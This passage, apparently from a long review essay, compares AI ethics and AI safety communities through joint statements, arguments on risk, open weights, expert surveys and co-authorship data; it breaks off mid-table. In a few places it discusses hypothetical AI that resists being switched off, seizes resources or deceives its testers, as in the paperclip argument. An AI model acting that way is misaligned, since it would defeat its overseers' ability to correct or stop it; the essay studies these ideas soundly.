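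Members of the two teams then wrote an essay together, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft. The essay lists eleven points of agreement, and the first two show how narrow the factual dispute is. The first is that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which the writers define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. The second is that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade.

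The three forecasters disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about when and how strong AGI might arrive. The forecasters' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop.

Everyone in the group agreed that companies do not yet know how to make AI reliably follow human values, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Nobody wanted current AI to have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can help manage AI even if its values remain imperfect, whereas the forecasters expect those safeguards to fail once AI is far more capable than people. This is a difference in policy core beliefs because it concerns what the problem is,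 but it is mostly factual, so evidence could narrow it.

Agreement among these people does not bind either community. Narayanan and Kapoor share many of the ethics community's doubts about AI companies, but they agreed with the forecasters that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Audrey Watters, a critic of AI in education, rejected their label in her 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

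### What progress to late 2026 changes

The joint essay also predicted that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but that the world would look much the same in early 2029, with AI still unable to discover new science independently.

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because a person shared the work, the result does not strictly refute the forecast about science, but it makes the forecast look much too cautious, at least for mathematics.

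Sceptics can point out that a computer can check a proof, but most work has no such test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The economy also looked fairly normal in spring 2026. Derek Thompson, a journalist far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, agreed with them that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

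Capabilities have grown about as fast as the forecasters predicted, while the effects on the economy have so far been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The main factual question now is whether AI can take over AI research. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

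This does not settle whether people can control such systems, because a machine may be very good at mathematics and still follow instructions. But anyone who put the chance of catastrophe near one in ten million because very capable AI seemed impossible now needs another reason for that estimate.

### What counts as evidence of risk

According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain that the safety community assigns probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, draws faulty analogies with nuclear weapons and circulated an invented story about an AI that tried to eliminate its operator. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and resort to insults such as "fearmongering". These complaints reflect a real disagreement about which side has the burden of proof.

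Safety advocates argue that people cannot learn about extinction by trial and error, because if governments wait for clear evidence of the danger, that evidence may be the catastrophe itself. But people could make the same argument about any disaster they can imagine. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but they want a stronger justification for rules that restrict people before any harm has occurred, especially if a milder measure would also work.

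*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also accuses AI technologists of comparing AI with nuclear dangers while ignoring that engineers dealt with those dangers by holding systems to agreed limits on risk. It argues that talk of speculative catastrophe and an arms race has helped the technologists abandon strict safety standards. Many safety advocates also want binding limits on risk, so the criticism applies better to companies that invoke existential risk to justify moving faster than to people who invoke it to ask for a pause.

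The two fields make similar arguments about how to test current AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort the arguments in the 163 papers that discussed both fields' concerns in some depth. About three quarters of the papers from each side discussed whether claims about safety rest on good enough evidence. One ethics paper objected that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper warned that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may only be detecting the word "not" or something similar. Nobody independently checked the language model's sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

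The disagreement about the burden of proof belongs to the policy core and probably isn't deeper, because neither side is consistently cautious. An ethics researcher may want a company to prove that its face-recognition system is fair before selling it, yet object when a safety researcher wants the same company to prove that its next model is controllable before training it. Disputes about whether a benchmark works are secondary, and better measurement could settle many of them.

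### Dangerous goals or powerful owners

The classic argument that AI could go rogue has two steps, which Kasirzadeh takes from Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly every goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A superintelligent machine told to make paperclips might therefore kill people, without malice, to stop them from interfering.

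In an older version of the argument, which Kasirzadeh traces to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI seizes the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis without seizing those resources. That is reassuring about Claude but is little evidence against the argument, which concerns systems that could overpower everyone who tried to stop them.

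Ethics researchers look for the cause of harm in people's decisions, as Gebru and colleagues did in their reply to the pause letter. In the paperclip thought experiment, they can reasonably ask who gave the machine its goal, who connected it to the factories, and who profited from the rush. Bristow and colleagues add that the ethics community believes developers can address social harms, whereas the safety community is more sceptical of how much developers can prevent.

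Two imaginary cases illustrate the difference. In the first, a well-run public laboratory with no profit motive builds a superintelligent system. Most safety researchers would still fear it, but someone who blames corporate power should be much less worried. In the second, a company builds a system that obeys its owner perfectly. That would solve the technical problem of control, but it might make the ethics community's problem worse, because the owner could use the system for surveillance or to replace workers. Safety researchers also worry about powerful people misusing obedient AI, so the second case divides the communities less than the first.

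Beliefs about what causes a problem are part of the policy core, and the two camps' beliefs about causes are compatible. A system with badly chosen goals is more dangerous when a company releases it early to beat competitors. Raji and Dobbe's study of the fatal Uber crash found a similar mix of technical and organisational failure.

### Whether AI companies can be partners

Many safety researchers work with AI companies because the companies have the most advanced models, and they think somebody has to study those models before the public gets them. They also argue that if all the cautious people left, the work would continue without them. Critics in the ethics community answer that working with the companies makes the firms that cause the harm look respectable, and that people who depend on a company for access or wages will hesitate to oppose it.

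The companies' own warnings do not settle this disagreement. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. A safety researcher may see this as a useful admission, while a critic may see it as advertising how powerful the product is.

A case from May 2026 supports distrust of what companies publish about their own systems. Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined the announcement and found that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the agents had copied from existing software. Kapoor and his colleagues did credit Google with publishing the exact cost, and thought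 the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work alone for long periods.

Part of this disagreement is strategic. If researchers could study the most advanced models without a company's permission, fewer of them would need to stay on good terms with the companies, and the argument about who is compromised would lose much of its force. The rest is a policy core disagreement over who should decide how AI develops. Even so, the joint essay called for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety measures and for stronger protection for employees who report problems, rather than relying on goodwill.

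### Whether model weights should be open

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot withdraw them.

Supporters of restrictions worry mainly about misuse. *AI and cheap weapons* argues that the skills that make a model valuable often also help people make weapons. A model that helps medical researchers study dangerous viruses could also help someone design one. Once a thief steals such a model or its owner releases it, anyone who obtains a copy gets that ability for free.

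Opponents worry about who will control AI if the public cannot. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper arguing that open models protect users against "a reversal in corporate strategy", such as a company withdrawing or changing a product they depend on. But openness alone may not spread power widely. Another paper in the same collection warns that open access can be "colonial" when poorer countries cannot afford to use it.

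Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is practical. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so a restriction would cause little delay. Nuclear non-proliferation worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. To keep dangerous abilities from the public, a government would have to license models, perhaps even limit what people could use over the internet, and tighten the rules as the technology improved.

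They compare this with the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually gave way, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. They also point to free tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders learned to use before attackers did too much damage. They would instead build resilience by helping hospitals, schools and power grids withstand attacks, and by checking orders for synthetic biological material.

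The comparison with software has limits, which Kapoor and Narayanan partly admit. Attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when a 15-year-old could bring down major websites. Attackers also don't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt a new tool. And a software company can patch its product overnight, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so there are other places to stop it.

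*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the general difficulty as a choice between control and distribution, where a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Some of the open-weights dispute is secondary. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls on chips a modest measure, and they see some value in evaluating models before release if this gives defenders time to prepare. A short delay for unusually dangerous models might therefore be open to bargaining. The disagreement is about the policy core when someone would reject every restriction because they think no government or company should have that power.

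### Which beliefs two measures need

Mandatory independent audits and limits on open weights both restrict developers, but they ask supporters to believe very different things.

| Disputed belief | Mandatory independent audits | Limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Future people count heavily | Not needed | Not needed |
| Uncontrollable AI is coming | Not needed | Not needed, since people could misuse obedient AI |
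| Evidence | Present failures are reason enough | Government should act before a disaster proves the danger |
| Cause of harm | Either the system or its owners | Members of the public could do catastrophic harm with the model |
| AI companies | Their own reports are not enough | Whoever keeps the weights is safer than the public |
| Openness | Either view | Misuse is a greater danger than concentrated power |

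Ethics and safety researchers can both support audits, even if one group wants to find out whether a hiring system discriminates and the other whether a model deceives its testers. The joint essay's writers disagree about nearly everything beyond the next few years, but they all wanted independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems during training and again at the end.

The two sides would still have to agree on what auditors look for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe ethics research on auditing that covers bias tests and documentation of data and models, while the safety researchers they cite favour risk assessments and "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough. An audit law could require both. A tight budget would revive the dispute over priorities, as would a law that let companies choose their own auditors. Agreement has also not been enough to produce a law.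 In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States on transparency, audits or legal protection for independent safety researchers.

Supporting limits on open weights requires more assumptions. A supporter has to think that misuse could be catastrophic, that the limits would work for long enough to matter, and that the people who keep the weights will not abuse them. Neither longtermism nor a belief in rogue AI implies these assumptions. Someone who expects superintelligence might oppose the limits because they fear leaving it to two or three companies, while someone who thinks superintelligence is nonsense might support them because they fear biological weapons. Such limits are therefore likely to cause disagreement within each community as well as between them.

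### Risks that accumulate

Kasirzadeh tries to join the two views by questioning whether an existential catastrophe has to be a single event. Ord defines it as "the decisive moment of human history", and the story of the paperclip machine fits this definition. Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Climate change is similar, since no single emission does much harm.

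She uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance spreads through connections, grows through feedback, and may push the whole system past a threshold. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democracy further. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything, while an accumulative one results from the combined damage of many ordinary systems, each harming part of society.

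She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments struggling with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

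Each letter of MISTER stands for a subject that the ethics community already studies. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on surveillance or disinformation also addresses existential risk, and the two communities need not compete over whose concerns come first. She adds that not every social harm has existential implications.

The scenario shows that such a path is conceivable, but she does not estimate how likely it is. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted recovered. She answers the objection that accumulating harms are too complicated to predict by saying that the complexity is realistic and that governments should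 monitor for warning signs. But she does not say where the critical thresholds are, and without them a regulator would not know when to act.

Kasirzadeh's account also leaves the deep moral disagreement unresolved. Someone who thinks a wrongful arrest matters because of the harm to the person arrested will not want its importance to depend on a chain of events that ends in world war. Those who expect superintelligence within five years may accept everything she writes about slow decline and still think there will be no time for it to happen.

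She recommends combining two approaches. For decisive risk, she proposes central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she proposes many regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government could set up both, and audits would help both. But the central authority would need considerable power over who may build and release advanced models, and people who oppose limits on open weights fear that power.

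## What surveys and interviews of experts show

Published arguments show which disagreements exist, but not how many people hold each view. Several research teams have therefore questioned AI experts, and one has analysed long interviews with experts. Most of the people questioned were AI researchers who mainly work on neither ethics nor safety, so the results are better evidence about the wider profession than about the two communities.

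### What AI researchers worry about most

A team at University College London (UCL), funded partly by the Responsible AI UK programme, ran what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI preprints and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys, or 4.3% of those invited. About three quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English.

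One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, putting some in up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written for Responsible AI UK, that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. That group was only slightly larger, at 4.0%. Adding the categories for advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%.

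O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% figure a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks. But the ethics community's concerns also got small shares in the same table, with bias at 4.5%, privacy at 4.0%, concentration of power at 3.9% and inequality at 3.8%. When people may name only one worry, their answers spread across dozens of categories and each category's share is small. These figures therefore don't reliably show that AI researchers are unconcerned about extinction, at 3.4%, or about bias.

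The researchers' worries varied with their expectations of AI and with their gender. About half (51%) thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% and 10% of these groups, respectively. Bias was named by 8% of women and 4% of men.

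### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

A smaller survey, Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts what they believe about catastrophic risk and how much they know about the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded (about 10%). Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship in Cambridge but doesn't give its dates. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The survey had no separate group for ethics researchers.

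Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings for four of them.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
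| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. It is easy to read too much into this result, the survey's best known, because agreeing that somebody ought to be concerned about a danger is a weak commitment. Since 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

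The safety researchers' answers look very different from everyone else's, but very few safety researchers took part. All their averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

Field found that the beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, thought they could switch it off, and wanted AGI sooner. People in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself. These clusters don't correspond to the ethics and safety communities. Someone in the ethics community may well see AI as a tool and still want strict rules for its owners, whereas people in Field's first cluster sound more like the industry optimists whom both communities oppose. One respondent came close to the ethics view, writing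 that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways."

Many respondents did not know the safety field's vocabulary. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the second step in the paperclip argument, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, one of the problems that Amodei and colleagues named. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the results, that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

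Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with thinking the risks are overstated, and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample know these terms from their jobs.

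As a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave respondents one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then asked for their ratings again. Their answers barely changed, and Field could not show that any of the texts had an effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need better information, because the extracts were short and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

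### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The headline results seem to contradict each other. About 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, yet 78% of Field's experts said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports a third survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question described the danger, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

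*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of the questions, about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

One person's views could be consistent with all of these results. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity, believes that engineers should take that risk seriously, and worries most about criminals using AI for fraud. She would be among Field's 78%, match the median in the 2023 survey, and be among the 97% in the UCL survey who did not name existential risk.

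The UCL survey shows how large this effect can be. When respondents wrote their own answers, 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry. When they could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, according to Tech Brew (2025). Likewise, only 1.1% named training data as their main worry, but more than 65% thought companies should need permission to train on people's text and images, or at least have to let them opt out. A small share in the open question is therefore poor evidence that few researchers would support a law on the subject, whether training data or extinction.

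Question wording also affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when they were asked about fully automating labour instead of machines that can do the same work.

The two survey teams disagree about which kind of question is worth asking. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that a single probability hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts, which runs that survey, responds to critics in general in its *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Both kinds of question are useful, since the first measures what is on people's minds and the second measures what they believe when asked.

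The median answer of 5% is 40,000 times the probability at which preventing extinction became the better choice in the earlier example of the faulty medical software. If most researchers ranked dangers by expected deaths, far more than 3% should have named extinction as their main worry. The low share who did may mean that people care about more than the number of deaths, or that they don't take their own probabilities very seriously, but the evidence is only suggestive because the samples differ.

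### Whether the disagreement is about facts or values

Surveys record experts' conclusions better than their reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong 2026; first version December 2025, revised September 2026) tried to recover those reasons from conversation. It used nearly all the episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, which are two- to three-hour interviews with technologists, scientists and critics.

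Language models did most of the analysis. Two models separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including premises the guest left unstated, and a third model reconciled the results. The models labelled each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they identified the premises that clashed and picked out the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

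On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The second column below shows how common each kind of premise was in the existential-risk debate, and the other columns show how often each kind was the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
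| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

About 85% of the root disagreements about existential risk concern factual premises, counting forecasts and claims about causes, and 11% concern values. The speakers seldom disputed what AI can do today. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

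Values mattered more when the subject was closer to daily life. In the debate about whether AI companions harm human relationships, value judgments made up about a third of the disagreements, although the debate was small and that share was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate some jobs. They disagreed partly about whether a change that benefits people on average still requires urgent help for those it hurts, a question the ethics community often asks.

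Koçak and colleagues respond to the objection that people leave their values unstated because they consider them self-evident. They say their method also recovers unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value judgments it found. They also cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months but barely moved closer together. Its organisers, too, traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs. Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted 200 of the arguments in Koçak and colleagues' study, and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the later step of deciding which premises clashed and why.

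The study has a more serious limitation when applied to the dispute between ethics and safety. Its models compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic, so they could not detect disagreement about which topic deserves attention. If one guest had talked only about extinction and another only about surveillance, the method would have found no conflict between them, even if each thought the other's topic was a waste of time. Values are most likely to divide the two communities over such priorities. The study is good evidence that people who argue about the chance of catastrophe differ mostly over facts and forecasts, which evidence can change, but it is much weaker evidence that the same is true of the ethics and safety communities.

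### What each field accepts as evidence

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues' *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026) is the only one of these studies that deliberately recruited from both fields. It surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. It recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, but also invited people openly on social media, so it has no meaningful response rate.

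The survey grouped respondents by type of research instead of asking them to choose between "ethics" and "safety". It included 32 technical researchers (including those who work on alignment or model testing), 26 sociotechnical researchers (including those who study fairness), 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on philosophy or theory. The categories are loose, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one.

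Each expert judged four scenarios: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction caused by misaligned AI. For each, they rated the level of risk, the likelihood that the harm had already appeared, and the usefulness of four ways to study it. Some of these methods involved people, such as testing a fairness feature on human judges, and others did not, such as running a benchmark.

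The groups' risk ratings did not differ significantly on any of the four scenarios, though with so few people, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The result still doesn't fit the idea that technical researchers fear only extinction and everyone else fears only bias. Governance researchers saw the harms as more imminent than the others did.

The clearest difference was about methods. When a harm was serious and already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points more useful than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers' preference for these methods was 0.32 points weaker. The preference also weakened by 0.33 points for future harms, which is understandable because nobody can yet observe the people harmed. Part of the difference in standards may therefore come from the harms each field studies rather than its opinion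 of the methods.

In the interviews, experts from several disciplines criticised benchmarks that reduce a complicated harm to a single number. One technical researcher called such scores "totally arbitrary". Another thought that evidence from interviews might be easier to manipulate than statistics. A sociotechnical researcher answered such doubts by saying that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good. A governance researcher complained that the studies AI policy needs do not exist yet.

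Money and careers also shape what people accept as evidence. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost $300,000. In the survey, experts rated lack of time and funding as their biggest obstacles. One woman avoided studies with human participants because she feared that colleagues in her theoretical group would see them as "woman" research. Some of this disagreement is strategic, meaning that it would fade if the incentives changed.

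Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines. ACF scholars expect rivals to learn from each other in respected forums with professional norms, and the conference where Bo and colleagues recruited interviewees is an attempt at such a forum. The interviewees liked the idea, but one thought the efforts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year", and another said "the safety groups have money and presence". The researchers all have experience studying human participants, and people who volunteer for an interview on the subject probably value such work, so resistance to it may be stronger than these results suggest.

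### The missing survey

No published survey appears to have asked identified members of both the AI ethics and AI safety communities about the same policy options. Bo and colleagues reached both communities but asked about research methods. Field asked when people should build AGI but not which laws respondents wanted, and had no ethics group to compare with the safety researchers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* covers 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, whatever their field. Researchers have also asked state legislators and the public about AI policy, but those answers don't show what either community thinks.

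In the UCL survey's policy questions, two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, though the survey did not define "open source". More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These are majorities of AI researchers as a whole, so a small community among them could hold the opposite view without changing the results.

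A useful survey would collect confidential views from people in each community on measures such as mandatory audits, developer liability, licences, limits on open weights and a pause. Respondents would also give their reasons and rate the same measures when the other community proposes them. Similar answers from both communities would suggest that their public quarrel is mostly about competition. If they agreed on audits but not on licences or open weights, that would suggest a policy core disagreement about who should decide.

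Finding respondents might be the hardest part of surveying experts. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell complained that the 2023 survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences. The organisers had invited her, but she did not take part because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

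## What publication and co-authorship records show

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship records to measure how often ethics and safety researchers write papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether researchers in each field discuss the other field at all. Both teams found a wide gap between the two bodies of research, but that gap by itself is not evidence of two political camps.

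### Which papers count as ethics or safety

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

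The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched, divided by the total number of keywords it matched across both lists. Papers that scored 1 were labelled pure safety, those that scored 0 pure ethics, and the rest mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Authors were labelled in the same way, using the scores of all their papers.

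Some of these keywords are very broad. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "interpretability", so a paper on testing a hiring system for gender bias could be labelled mixed even if it has nothing to do with loss of control. In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the safety list wrongly flagged 41% of the papers it should have ignored, and the ethics list 56%. The language model corrected many of these errors, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with 91% and 94% of them. But the model was used only to decide which papers stayed in the study, and the labels still came from the keywords.

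For *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller also used. Only research on highly capable systems, such as work on misalignment, misuse or loss of control, counted as safety. General work on making systems robust or explaining their decisions went into a separate category. Silva's ethics labels agree closely with Roytburg and Miller's, but the safety category is narrower. Anyone measuring the distance between the fields must first decide whether, for example, making an image classifier handle blurry photographs counts as AI safety.

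### How often the two fields write together

Roytburg and Miller built a network that links any two people who have written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% led to another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

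These percentages are consistent with each other. They imply about 77 links within ethics and 36 between the two fields for every 100 within safety, so 177 of every 213 links, or 83.1%, are within a field. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would have been. Researchers prefer to write with people in their own field.

However, the sum works only if everyone in the network belongs to one of two groups, and Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as mixed. They cannot have left the mixed authors out, because homophily would then be 100% by definition. Pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers, and pure ethics authors have written only pure ethics papers, so no one in one group can have written a paper with someone in the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have put each mixed author on one side or the other,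 but they do not explain how. They also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which is hard to reconcile with a network in which half the people are mixed.

The 51% could mean that many established researchers work on both fields' problems, which would count against the idea of two camps. The broad keywords could also have produced it. Only 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed, and someone with ten papers needs just one stray keyword to be counted as mixed.

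Roytburg and Miller's other main measure is the number of co-authorship steps between two people. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ana and Carla are two steps apart. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other. When they kept the same network but shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 21.5%. The two fields are farther apart than chance would make them, though not by much.

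| Connected within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics research is scattered, so part of the distance between the two fields comes from distance within ethics. At seven steps, pairs with one researcher from each field no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for pairs within a field.

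It is also unclear whether a gap of this size is unusual. People write papers with others who know the same subject, so almost any two specialisms would show more homophily than shuffled labels, which remove any effect of specialisation. A fairer comparison would be with two neighbouring fields that are not in conflict, such as computer vision and language processing, but Roytburg and Miller did not make one.

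They partly blame separate conferences for the divide, and Silva's figures suggest that this separation is one-sided. About two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the large machine-learning and language conferences, as did 97.1% of safety papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

### Whether contact depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. They ranked authors by their number of co-authors and took the top 1%, about 46 people. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers ran through this group.

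They compared this result with two artificial networks. One kept everybody's real co-authors but gave each person a random label. The other kept the number of co-authors each person had but chose those co-authors at random.

| Share of chains through the best-connected authors | Real network | Random labels | Random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
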